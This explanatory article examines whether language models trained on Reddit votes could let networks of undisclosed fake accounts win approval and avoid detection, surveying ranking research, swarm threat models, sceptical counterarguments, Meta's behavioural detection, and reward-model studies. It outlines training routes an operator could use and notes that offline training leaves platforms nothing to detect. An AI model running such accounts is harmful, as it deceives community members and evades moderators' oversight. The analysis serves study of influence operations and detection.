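# Fake account networks trained on upvotes: can language models learn to win community approval, and can platforms detect them?

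## How votes, reputation and fake accounts work

Reddit is a discussion website with more than 100,000 active topic communities, called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. Users post links, pictures or text, and other users comment underneath. Anyone with an account can upvote a post or comment to show approval, or downvote it to show disapproval. In its annual report for 2024 (*Form 10-K*), Reddit reported about 102 million daily visitors and an archive of more than 20 billion comments.

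Votes determine what people on the site see, and they add up to a reputation for the account that receives them. Both effects make votes worth faking, and people were doing so long before chatbots existed. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. The newer worry is that someone running many fake accounts could train a language model on old votes, which record what each community liked. The accounts might then win real approval from users who don't know who is behind them. Whether this could work depends partly on what a vote measures.

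### Votes and visibility

The score of a post or comment is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Everything on Reddit starts with one upvote, its author's standing notwithstanding, and rises or sinks from there. For years the site ranked posts within a subreddit by a public formula, which Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gave as:

hot score = log(upvotes − downvotes) − (age in minutes ÷ 750)

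Reddit's code took the base-10 logarithm of a post's score, so the first votes counted far more than later ones. Going from a score of 1 to 2 raised a post as much as being posted three and three-quarter hours later would have, while going from 100 to 101 equalled only about three minutes.

Reddit ranks comments differently from posts. It sorts each comment against the other replies to the same post or parent comment, and the default order favours a high share of upvotes over recency. A comment starts to disappear from view when its score falls below zero, according to the how-to site Online Tech Tips.

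An early vote also matters because it changes who sees the item next. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, measured the effect of early votes on the live site between September 2013 and January 2014. Their program picked 93,019 new posts, randomly gave each one an upvote, a downvote or no vote, and recorded the score four days later. Excluding the program's own vote, a single upvote raised the final score by 11% on average and a downvote lowered it by 5%. Upvoted posts were also about 25% more likely than untouched ones to reach a score of 2,000.

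The same experiment on 96,486 comments had different results. One downvote cut a comment's final score by 37% on average. One upvote did not reliably raise the average final score, though tests on the full distribution of scores showed a small benefit when the vote came early and none when it came an hour after the comment. Glenski and Weninger attributed the harm from downvotes to reduced visibility, because Reddit then showed only the top 200 comments in a thread by default and one downvote in a busy thread could push a comment out of that view.

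Position alone has a large effect on an article's score. On Hacker News, a similar site for programmers, Stoddard compared articles that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes and within half an hour of submission. Which page they landed on depended mostly on what else was in the ranking at that moment. Articles that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

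Reddit's feeds have since become more complicated, and the company does not fully publish how they work. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) reconstructed part of how r/popular, a feed of busy posts from across the site, works by recording its top 100 posts every two minutes for eleven months in 2022 and 2023. A post with twice as many votes in the previous ten minutes as another had 161% greater odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later. Activity dropped sharply below rank 80. The study was observational. Oddly, when recent activity was held constant, posts with higher total scores had lower odds of staying in the top 50. Chan and colleagues suspect this was due to some influence they could not observe.

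So luck and timing explain only part of a high score. Stoddard estimated how popular each article would have been if all had received the same exposure, and found that actual popularity tracked this estimate more closely than earlier experiments had led researchers to expect. A comment's wording also affects its score, according to research surveyed in *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), a study of how AI search tools select Reddit comments. Votes therefore give a model trained on them a real signal about what a community likes, mixed with a good deal of noise from who posted first.

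### Karma and account age

Karma is Reddit's running total of the votes an account has received, with separate counts for posts and comments. *Expressing Trust with Temporal Frequency of User Interaction in Online Communities* (2019) treats the two counts as measures of how much a user has contributed, and notes that Reddit does not disclose the exact calculation. The account's profile page shows the total next to the account's age.

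Many subreddits refuse posts from accounts that are too new or have too little karma. This filter takes unpaid moderators little effort, and it forces a spammer who loses an account to wait and earn approval again before a replacement is useful. It also blocks honest newcomers. In August 2026 Reddit called such thresholds "invisible barriers", though Social Media Today reported that the company acknowledged they exist to protect communities. Stuff (2026) reported that Reddit plans to rely on them less.

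An account's age shows how long ago it was created, and its karma shows that other users approved of something it posted somewhere on the site. A joke about cats can earn more karma than a careful answer about medicine. Neither number shows that a person wrote the comments. Moderators used to be able to assume that one had, because writing hundreds of comments that a community liked took many hours. A language model can now do most of that work.

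Ordinary readers have even less information about an account. Glenski and Weninger looked for pairs of Reddit users who often talked to each other, and found that more than 99.9% of comments replied to someone the commenter had never replied to before. Nearly every conversation on Reddit is between strangers, so readers can judge an account only by the comment, its score and the profile, which few of them open.

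### Bots, sockpuppets and coordinated accounts

A social bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software. Many are useful and open about being bots. Reddit, for example, gives developers tools to build bots for their communities, and a labelled bot could post a reminder of the rules under every new thread. Automation alone does not make an account inauthentic, but an unlabelled bot that chats about its weekend misleads readers, who take it for a person.

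A sockpuppet is a false identity that a person runs. Vice mentions a scientist who used sockpuppets to promote his own work on Reddit, where other users mistook the praise for independent opinion. Writers often use the word more loosely for any fake account, including those run by scripts.

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means several accounts acting together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. Facebook coined the phrase in late 2018 for networks of accounts meant to "mislead people about who they are and what they are doing". In 2014, before the phrase existed, The Register reported that researchers at the security firm Thinkst had found groups of accounts with consecutive identification numbers in the comment sections of news sites. The accounts appeared on the same forums, repeated the same comments and boosted one another's posts, but nobody established who ran them.

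The term covers only behavior that is both coordinated and inauthentic. Reddit users call it brigading when members of one subreddit go to another to downvote its comments. Brigading is coordinated, but the participants may all be real people using their own accounts. A sockpuppet acting alone is inauthentic but not coordinated.

These terms overlap because they describe different things: who or what writes, whether the identity is false, and whether accounts work together. A network of accounts that uses a language model could fit all of them. In the best-known recent case, which came close, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments from multiple undisclosed accounts on the debating forum r/changemyview (Ho, 2025).

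### Two older studies of coordinated voting

In 2014 Thinkst also ran fake accounts of its own, with funding from the US broadcaster Radio Free Asia, to test how far such accounts could shift what readers of Reddit and other sites saw. Its researchers operated 50 accounts on r/netsec, a computer security subreddit with some 130,000 subscribers, and easily sent posts to the top of it. On r/worldnews, which had over six million subscribers and far more voting, they had less success promoting posts but still lowered one from 70 points to 30. The r/netsec moderators identified 20 of the 50 accounts. The community learned the details only the following year, when the researchers apologised.

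The figure of 20 in 50 is limited evidence because it comes from one subreddit and was reported by the people who ran the accounts. Votes on Reddit are anonymous, so moderators could not see who had voted for what. Reddit holds those records but did not answer Vice's request for comment. The test shows that a few dozen votes could steer a mid-sized community a decade ago. Because the accounts were used mainly to vote, it provides little evidence about whether fake accounts could write comments that the community would like.

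Mehta, State and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Impact of Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on Content Recommendations*, built a simulated Reddit, which avoided deceiving real users. They started with 5,000 of the most active r/politics users and about five million of their posts and comments. They used the histories of 2,500 of these users to set how often each simulated user would visit different kinds of subreddit and whether that user would vote, comment, post or do nothing. They ran the simulation with and without accounts that acted together to target particular content, using five of Reddit's sort orders: "new", "top", "rising", "controversial" and a personalised "best".

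The sort order greatly affected how often users saw disinformation. Views of disinformation climbed much higher over time under "controversial", which favours posts with many upvotes and many downvotes. They almost vanished under "rising", which favours recent posts with many comments and upvotes. One plausible reason is that under "controversial" even users who object to a planted post add to its reach when they downvote it. These are preliminary results from a workshop paper, and the model is coarse. It groups nearly 32,000 subreddits into 26 categories, and its sorting method ranked the right category first only about half the time. Its accounts have topics and votes but write no text, so the simulation cannot show what effect better-written comments would have.

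### Four ways a model can use votes

An off-the-shelf language model writes in a general-purpose style that regular users of a subreddit may find out of place. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a narrower set of examples, which makes it more likely to produce similar text. A vote-trained model is fine-tuned using votes or similar signs of approval, which can be done in several ways.

The simplest way to train a model on upvotes is imitation, in which the trainer collects high-scoring comments and fine-tunes the model to produce text like them. The model learns a community's usual length, tone, vocabulary and running jokes. But because the training data contains only successful comments, the model can't learn which of these features won the votes. If popular and ignored comments share the same jokes, the model learns the jokes anyway.

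Training on pairs of comments solves part of that problem. Each pair contains a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring comment, ideally replies to the same post. Preference optimisation trains the model to make the higher-scoring comment more likely and the other less likely. When both comments reply to the same post, its topic can't explain the difference in their scores, but timing still can. The higher-scoring comment may have been posted two hours earlier, and a trainer who ignores this will teach the model to copy whatever early commenters write.

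Another method leaves the writing model as it is and adds a judge. A reward model is a second model that learns from such pairs to predict which of two texts people will prefer, and it expresses the prediction as a score. The writing model produces several drafts, the reward model scores them, and the operator keeps the top one. This works only as well as the judge does. With enough drafts to choose from, the winner may be a text that the reward model overrates and that human readers would find strange. (A reward model can also guide further training of the writer, which makes the same weakness more lasting.)

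Finally, a model can post comments, train on the votes they receive, and repeat the process continually. This is the only method that trains the model on how a community responds to its own comments, and the only one that can follow changes in the community's taste. It is also slow and yields little data. In the Glenski and Weninger experiment, most comments never received a vote, so the model would learn nothing from most attempts. Every attempt is also public, so a moderator may notice it.

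Only live adjustment requires accounts on the platform during training. An operator can do the other kinds of training on archived comments, so the platform has nothing to detect until the accounts begin to post.

### Approval, persuasion and concealment

Discussions of fake accounts often treat being liked, being convincing and going unnoticed as one ability. Votes bear directly only on the first.

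Upvotes measure whether readers approve of a comment, which is different from whether it changed their minds. A comment that repeats what a community already believes may collect hundreds of votes without altering any opinions, while one that makes a few readers doubt their views may end with a negative score. Users of r/changemyview can record persuasion separately from votes by awarding a "delta" to a comment that changed their view. Training a model on scores alone does not reward persuasion and can discourage comments that challenge readers' beliefs.

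How easily a fake account can be detected depends on what the observer can see. A reader sees one comment, a moderator can go through an account's public history, and the platform can also see votes, log-in records and links between accounts. Comments that satisfy readers may do nothing to hide fifty accounts that always appear in the same threads. Approval may help an account avoid detection, because users have less reason to report a comment they like and karma gets the account past the entry thresholds. But it may also make detection more likely, because a popular comment draws more readers, any of whom may look through the account's history.

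## Three views of the threat

People who study online manipulation disagree about how much harm networks of AI-written accounts could do. Some researchers expect the accounts to blend into communities and improve with practice. Others think the danger is overstated, because poor writing never held propaganda back. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, argues that investigators catch the accounts by their behaviour, however good the writing is. All three views mainly concern political propaganda and scams, so the arguments need some adjustment before they apply to accounts trained to win votes on Reddit.

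### Swarms that blend in and improve

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, make a detailed case for alarm. The 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa, and the journal *Science* published their article in January 2026. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents, meaning programs that pursue a goal largely on their own, which:

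- keep persistent identities and memory
- coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content
- adapt in real time to engagement, platform cues and human responses
- need little human oversight
- can operate across several platforms

Older networks of fake accounts relied on repetition, fixed scripts and manual scheduling. An account with memory could behave more like a regular, for example by mentioning in June the tomato plants it asked about in April. Platforms have often caught fake accounts because the accounts acted too much alike to be independent. Schroeder and colleagues expect more varied accounts to get past older detectors that look for this similarity.

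Their claim about learning from audiences comes closest to vote training. Swarms could collect engagement data, which records how people respond to content, and with enough of it run "millions of micro-A/B tests". In such a test, a network might post two versions of an argument in comparable threads to see which does better, then pass that version to its other accounts. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that agents could use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to run thousands of experiments an hour.

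These are projections, and the authors give no example of a network that has run tests on this scale. On Reddit, each test would need at least two public comments that both drew enough votes to compare. Unlike copying a winning comment, training on it changes the model and so affects everything it writes afterwards. A swarm could improve by copying alone, so evidence that networks reuse their successful posts wouldn't show that anyone had trained a model on votes.

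Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think. A crowd's combined judgement can beat that of experts, but only if its members judge independently, and they don't if one operator controls a thousand of them. Fake accounts can also like one another's posts to make an opinion look popular. A companion essay by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, describes accounts that pick up local slang and build credibility over time before adapting their message to the audience's reactions.

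The *Science* paper calls these harms "conditional claims". According to the paper, they are most likely where recommendation systems and moderation reward coordinated messages, and where platforms value engagement above authenticity. The damage could be smaller if people moved to smaller communities or relied more on verified news outlets. Reddit, with its vote-based ranking and pseudonymous accounts, meets some of the conditions, though moderators can remove a suspicious account from their subreddit.

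*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, presents much of this as a forecast and reports no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. It predicts that mixed operations will come first, with people supplying strategy, local knowledge and access to accounts while models supply volume, translation and consistent characters. It also distinguishes swarms from centrally managed networks of invented characters. Fifty Reddit accounts run by one person on a vote-trained model would probably be such a network, so the hypothesis about upvotes could be true even if autonomous swarms never appear.

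### The case that the danger is overstated

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) examined the fear that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to individuals. It concluded that existing research pointed to modest effects at best. After the 2024 elections, *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argued that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen.

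Simon and Altay's argument starts from demand. False stories were abundant and easy to produce before chatbots, yet the average internet user saw few of them. A small group of very active users consumed most of the misinformation, often because they went looking for it. Extra supply changes what people read only if they want more than they can already find, and Simon and Altay see little sign that they do. New posts also have to compete for the same limited reading time, and the paper calls getting seen "the main bottleneck".

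They also think better-quality misinformation would change little. Propagandists have long had Photoshop but often settle for an old photograph with a false caption, because crude material is "good enough" for people who like the story it supports. People also consume far more reliable news than misinformation, so the 2023 essay estimates that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance toward misinformation.

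Simon and colleagues argue that AI lowers the cost of writing a tailored message but not the cost of getting it to the right person. Part of their argument in 2023 was that language models held no direct information about their users, but two years later Simon and Altay acknowledged that ChatGPT could now remember users' preferences and that models could guess people's location and occupation from their Reddit posts. They still doubted that tailoring would have much effect, citing experiments in which political messages that GPT-4 tailored to their readers were not significantly more persuasive than its general ones.

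A large body of research shows that mass persuasion is hard. *Don't Panic Yet* cites an analysis of 40 field experiments which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, campaigners showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and barely affected turnout. Simon and Altay accept that a conversation with a language model can change opinions, including belief in conspiracy theories. But the participants in those studies were paid to have the conversation, as Simon and Altay point out, while a Reddit user can scroll past.

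Neither work discusses training on votes. Their argument could be extended to say that vote training would add little, since ordinary models already write acceptable comments. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the evidence on misinformation, which is about whether people believe false claims, not whether they upvote pleasant comments.

The sceptics' point about reach also needs changing for Reddit. An advertiser pays to put each message in front of readers, whereas a comment that collects votes can rise in its thread and gain readers for free. If training on votes worked, it would therefore ease the limit on reach that the sceptics describe. Their argument that readers trust familiar sources is also weaker on Reddit, because users mostly read comments by strangers. Demand remains a serious objection, since giving a community more of what it already likes does not necessarily change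 anyone's mind.

The two camps also partly address different threats. In a footnote, Simon and colleagues mention that chatbots posing as people might form relationships with users and only later feed them misinformation, but they set the idea aside as "entirely speculative". That scenario is close to what the swarm authors fear most, so the 2023 essay answers worries about floods of fake news better than worries about fake accounts that slowly gain users' trust.

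### What the 2016 Twitter operation showed

The best-known test of whether such operations work predates modern chatbots. During the 2016 US election, staff at the Internet Research Agency, which was closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) linked surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts that had appeared in their feeds. The surveys asked the same people about their views in April 2016 and just before the election, and a follow-up recorded how they voted.

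Eady and colleagues estimate that posts from the operation's accounts could have reached 32 million Americans, but 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many of the Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the material mostly went to people who were already likely to favour Donald Trump.

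The researchers then compared changes in people's views with how many of the posts had reached them. They found no meaningful relationship between this exposure and opinions on eight policy issues, how far apart people thought the candidates were, or voting. For all but one of 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation, they could rule out a relationship larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, a small shift relative to how much people differ. For voting, they estimated a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

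This is good evidence against a large direct effect on ordinary users, but it has limits. The study was observational and covered only Twitter. One per cent of the sample is about 15 people, so the results for heavy exposure rest on very few respondents, most of them probably committed Republicans. The study also measured only possible exposure, since people may not have read the posts in their feeds. Eady and colleagues note that the operation could have had indirect effects, for example by making Americans doubt their elections.

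Schroeder and colleagues discuss this study and respond that the operation shows the limits of human labour. People are expensive, post slowly and can test only so many messages, and AI could remove those limits. They add that the operation may not have failed by its own standards, since it also aimed to spread distrust. (They say 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content, but the 70% is a share of all exposures, not of the content.)

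The reply addresses the number of posts better than it addresses who saw them. More staff, human or artificial, would not by themselves have gotten the posts to people who didn't already agree with them. The swarm paper's answer is that agents could map a social network and choose which communities to join, but this can't be tested with the 2016 data.

Two less-quoted findings from Eady and colleagues lend some support to the case for concern. Just 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the Russian content in respondents' feeds. Most exposures came through retweets by ordinary accounts that respondents followed, and this share reached 75–80% by election day. A few accounts had found material that real users wanted to pass on, while the rest had almost no audience. Training on audience response is supposed to make typical accounts perform more like the best ones. If it did, an operation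 could gain reach without posting more, though the 2016 results give little reason to expect that the extra readers would change their minds.

### Detection by behaviour

Meta's security staff have argued for years that platforms should detect fake accounts by how they behave, not by what they write. David Agranovich, the company's threat disruption policy director, said at a press briefing in May 2024 that Meta's "focus on behavior rather than content" appeared to be effective against operations that used AI, Dawn reported.

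Operators of fake accounts leave traces that the platform can see, and accounts that serve the same purpose tend to be linked. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes a system called Deep Entity Classification, which examines how each account behaves and connects to others. It looks for patterns such as bursts of friend requests, unusual posting and coordinated action. Making comments funnier or better suited to the community does not weaken these signals.

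By the following year, every coordinated network described in Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) used generative AI in some form, from profile pictures to automated comments. Meta says it found the networks by analysing behaviour, technical traces and the connections between accounts, signals it calls "difficult to mask entirely, even with AI".

That record shows that AI-written text doesn't make a network safe from detection. It can't show how often Meta catches such networks, because Meta can describe only the ones it found and has an interest in appearing to be in control. Facebook also has an advantage over Reddit because its users have lists of friends, and a fake person's friendships can look odd.

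The researchers who warn of AI swarms also want platforms to look for statistically unlikely coordination rather than judge the content of posts. Marcus and colleagues say that searching for copied text no longer works because AI can write something different for every post. The disagreement is over how long the behavioural signals will last. Schroeder and colleagues describe an arms race in which operators will learn to imitate the patterns of real grassroots movements. Real movements can also appear suddenly and act together, so a detector strict enough to catch the imitations may flag some genuine ones.

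In its 2026 report, Meta calls its advantage real "but likely not indefinite" and predicts that the next phase may be shaped "less by content quality than by operational scale and adaptation speed". That prediction is close to the swarm argument. One reason to think Meta's advantage will outlast the one in spotting AI text is that attackers have less data to learn from. Anyone can collect millions of human comments to imitate, but the log-in and device records of ordinary users are mostly visible only to the platform.

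### The hypothesis as five premises

Five things must be true for a network of vote-trained accounts to be liked, trusted and unnoticed at a worthwhile cost, and each of the three camps disputes different ones.

| Premise | Who disputes it |
|---|---|
| Votes carry a signal that a model can learn. | None of the three. The swarm authors take it for granted that engagement data is informative. |
| Training on that signal produces text that people prefer. | The sceptics' argument implies that any gain would be small, because ordinary models already write well enough. |
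| The gain survives in live communities, where timing, competition and moderators also matter. | The sceptics, who think limited attention and existing demand matter more than quality. The swarm authors expect accounts to adapt, but only under favourable conditions. |
| Approval gives the accounts cover. | Meta, because votes from readers don't hide log-ins, shared behaviour or links between accounts. |
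| The cost is low enough to be worthwhile. | The sceptics, who say that reaching people is the expensive part, and Meta, which says that removing networks raises their operators' costs. The swarm authors expect AI to make operations much cheaper. |

The full hypothesis is less likely than any one of its five premises. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given that the ones above it were, the chance of all five being true would be only about a third. A weaker version could still matter. If the accounts win approval but this doesn't help them avoid detection, the platform may remove them after two months, but thousands of people may have read and upvoted their posts by then.

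## Can a model learn what a community upvotes?

The first of the five premises is the easiest to test because the test doesn't require running fake accounts. Researchers take old Reddit comments, hide the scores and count how often a model picks the higher-scoring comment. Trained models usually beat chance by 10 to 25 percentage points, so they can learn something from votes. How useful this would be to someone running fake accounts depends on how the researchers turned votes into training data and how much of a comment's score its wording can explain.

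### From votes to training pairs

A comment's raw score is hard to learn from because 200 upvotes may be exceptional in one subreddit and ordinary in another, and because earlier comments have more time to collect votes. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford addressed both problems in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, most of them for asking questions. Both comments in a pair respond to the same post, and the higher-scoring one was always posted later.

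Suppose someone asks how to rescue a sauce that has split. An answer posted at 9 o'clock ends up with a score of 40, and one posted at 11 o'clock ends up with 90. The dataset counts the later answer as preferred because it scored higher despite having less time to collect votes. If the 9 o'clock answer had scored higher, the dataset would leave the pair out, because the extra two hours could explain the difference.

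The rule discards every pair in which the earlier comment won, including those in which it was better. Comments that overtake earlier ones may also differ from other successful comments, for example by being long answers that took hours to write, so a model could learn what makes late comments succeed rather than what makes comments succeed in general. The dataset also includes only comments with a score of at least 2, meaning that somebody upvoted them, so a model trained on it learns nothing about the many comments that everyone ignored.

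The dataset is still in use. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), for example, draws on four of its subreddits. Other projects label comments differently. *LLUMI* (2026), which trained a model to help people write supportive replies in mental health subreddits, took its preferred comments from the top 2% by score and its rejected ones from the bottom 15%, with a gap of at least 15 points between the two. A gap that large is less likely to be luck, though posting early could still produce it. *KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) counted a comment as a success if it reached at least 40% of the score of the comment above it, which adjusts for community size but not for when the comment was posted.

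### What a reward model's number means

A reward model gives each comment a number, r. To turn two such numbers into a probability, researchers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two numbers. If the gap is zero, the model gives each comment a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring comment's chance rises to 65% at a gap of 0.62, 73% at a gap of 1 and 88% at a gap of 2.

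For each pair of comments, training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the comment that won. The penalty is 0.43 if that probability was 65% and 1.05 if it was 35%. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total penalty, which widens the gap between the numbers it gives to winning and losing comments.

Researchers then count how often the winner gets the higher number in pairs that the model has not seen. A model that is right 65% of the time on this test, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, would probably be less accurate at choosing the better of two drafts from the same writing model. Those drafts tend to be more alike than two comments by strangers, and similar comments are harder to rank.

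If the appeal of comments and the model's scores both follow bell curves, 65% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 between them. On average, the draft the model chose from a pair would then be about a quarter of a standard deviation more appealing than a random one. A perfect judge's choice would be a little over half a standard deviation more appealing.

The formula also assumes that a community has a single taste. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that this kind of training can act as a "hidden social welfare function", settling disagreements between groups without anyone having decided how. If 70% of a subreddit enjoys sarcasm and 30% can't stand it, the model learns that sarcasm wins approval. This matters for a network of fake accounts because a comment with a good score may still annoy the people most inclined to report it.

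### Early work on writing for upvotes

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) were among the first to train a text generator on Reddit votes, in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. They used GPT-2, a small early language model, and 4 million Reddit comments. In their method, offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed record of past actions and rewards instead of trying things out. A comment earned a reward of 10 if its votes were positive overall and 0 if negative. The program learned to estimate, word by word, how much reward a reply was likely to bring, and those estimates guided GPT-2's choice of words.

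The team trained a separate model to grade the results by predicting whether a comment would end up with a positive score. It predicted positive scores for about 49% of the comments after plain fine-tuning, 71% after fine-tuning on positive-scoring comments only, and 98% with the new method. In one version of the experiment, the program trained directly on the grading model's predictions and reached 100%.

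No Reddit user voted on any of these comments, and the grader readily predicted positive scores. Snell and colleagues also trained a version to avoid toxic language, with no reward for upvotes, and the grader predicted a positive score for 91% of its comments. When they ran the upvote-trained versions' comments through a toxicity filter, it rated every one as moderately toxic. This uniformity suggests that the program may have learned to keep producing one kind of reply that the grader overrated.

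Snell and colleagues instead asked people to judge how likely the comments were to be upvoted, but the answers were unreliable. Many of the comments were fragments such as "Thank you", whose appeal is hard to guess outside the thread, and the raters may not have known how Reddit users vote.

### Does it help to name the community?

Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, tested whether a model does better when it is told which subreddit it is writing for. They collected 1,371,271 training pairs from 187 subreddits about science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. They kept Stanford's rule about later comments and also required the preferred comment to have at least twice as many upvotes as the other. They took at most five pairs from each thread so that a few busy threads wouldn't dominate, and they dropped pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many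 sentences as the other.

A reward model trained without subreddit names picked the preferred comment 63.3% to 66.1% of the time, depending on the topic. Adding the name raised accuracy by 0.1 points (science) to 1.2 points (gender and sexuality). One reason for the small gain is that a post often reveals its subreddit. Kumar and colleagues compared writing models and found that the subreddit's name helped more when another program could not guess it from the question.

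These accuracies are lower than the 72–73% the Stanford team reported, even though Kumar and colleagues used a larger model. The choice of subreddits may explain part of the difference. The Stanford team looked for communities that value helpful and fairly objective answers, while Kumar and colleagues looked for ones that disagree with one another. Kumar and colleagues also dropped pairs of very unequal length, which removed an easy clue if readers tend to reward fuller answers.

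For the writing models, Kumar and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. It puts this quantity into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of r:

r = β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the old model)

The constant β controls how closely the new model must stay to the old one. A comment's r rises as the new model becomes more likely to write it. In 55% to 63% of comparisons, GPT-4 judged models trained this way to be better than models that had only imitated preferred comments. This supports the idea that a model can learn something from losing comments that it can't learn from preferred comments alone.

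Kumar and colleagues also showed human annotators questions from eight subreddits, each with two answers, and asked them to pick the one they thought would get more upvotes in that subreddit. Across 717 judgements, annotators chose the answer from the model given information about the subreddit 46.5% of the time and the answer from the model without it 37.1% of the time. The rest were ties. The difference was largest in r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%.

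The annotators guessed how other people would vote, and nobody posted the answers on Reddit. Only 58% of them used the subreddit at least occasionally, and newcomers prepared by browsing it for five to ten minutes. The annotators agreed with one another only modestly, scoring 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the winning model's output, 14.2% of answers were marked as gibberish or repetitive by at least one annotator, a problem newer models would mostly avoid.

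More importantly, both models were trained on votes. The result shows that a vote-trained model benefits from knowing its audience, but not how much better either model was than one trained without votes.

### What general-purpose models already know

Training on votes would add little if ordinary chatbots could already tell what a subreddit would upvote. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. Half came from the top 5% of scores in their subreddit and half from the bottom 70%. The paper measured the probability that a model would rank a random high-scoring comment above a random low-scoring one, which is 0.50 for guessing.

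The best chatbot, GPT-4o, scored 0.62, but only when given the comment the target replied to and a description of the subreddit. With the same information, two much smaller models fine-tuned on votes scored 0.70 and 0.71. ModernBERT, a text classifier trained separately for each subreddit, scored highest at 0.74, using only the target comment and some measurements of its language. Asking the chatbots to reason step by step did not reliably help.

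When given simple instructions, the chatbots also missed more than 80% of the high-scoring comments. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often underrated short jokes, swearing and references that only regulars would understand. It also overrated comments that sounded authoritative but fell short of the standards of expert communities such as r/AskHistorians. A model trained to be helpful and polite judges comments by different standards than longtime members of a gaming subreddit.

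This is some of the better evidence for the first premise, since models trained on a small amount of local voting data beat a far larger model that relied on general knowledge. But the comments date from 2016 and 2017, and newer chatbots have replaced the ones tested. Goyal and colleagues also compared comments from different threads, so a model could have gained accuracy by recognising the topics of popular threads. Their models did best on politics, a topic on which Kumar and colleagues, who compared comments on the same post, had some of their lowest accuracies. We would expect this difference if Goyal and colleagues' models gained some of their accuracy from recognising topics.

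*The Language of Approval* (2025) offers further support from 100 subreddits. It examined features visible when a comment is posted and found that their strongest and most stable links were with the comment's score.

General-purpose models can also overestimate how much a community will like something. *Community-Aware Assessment of Social Textual Engagement and Resonance* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify which of 1,485 online videos their audiences had liked. Experts who had read viewers' comments rated 27.6% of the videos as good or excellent. Claude Opus 4.5 found almost all of these, but only 31% of its picks were correct, barely better than calling every video a success. The figure was 40% for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning and 60% for a smaller model trained for the task. Videos are very different from Reddit comments, and the labels reflect expert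 opinion as well as audience reaction. Still, both studies found that general ability was not enough for a model to judge how good a comment or video must be to win a community's approval.

A chatbot that poorly predicts votes on other people's comments may still write decent comments itself. Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, examined GPT-4's replies to people seeking help in five subreddits about recovery from opioid use. Coders derived some of the norms used in the study from votes, by comparing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies posted to the same post around the same time and working out what might explain the difference. Other norms came from written rules and earlier research.

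A second language model then checked GPT-4's replies against the list. About 85% avoided overloading the reader with information, and 60% offered reassurance. But 35% gave the kind of directive advice these communities discourage, and 40% offered support that didn't fit the person's needs. The researchers did not post the replies, so how members would have voted is unknown. An ordinary model seems to follow many unwritten rules already, and the ones it breaks seem specific enough that training on a community's votes could plausibly help.

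### Learning from what a community accepts

Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, found a way to learn a community's preferences without data on which comments did better. Their method relies on the idea that replies a community accepts tend to resemble one another, so how typical a reply is can be used to estimate how much approval it would get.

The program converts every comment into a list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings have similar lists. Given a new post, it finds the 150 most similar older posts. It then gives a candidate reply a high score if its list is close to those of many replies to the older posts, and a low score if it is far from them. To train a writing model, the program treats the higher-scoring reply as the preferred one and applies standard preference optimisation.

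Gerard and Volkova tested the marks on pairs from seven of the Stanford subreddits and compared them with a reward model trained on people's votes.

| Subreddit | Accuracy from typicality alone | Accuracy after training on votes |
|---|---|---|
| r/askhistorians | 72% | 74% |
| r/askhr | 71% | 75% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 65% | 72% |
| r/asksocialscience | 64% | 80% |
| r/changemyview | 61% | 68% |
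| r/askbaking | 60% | 65% |
| r/askculinary | 57% | 72% |

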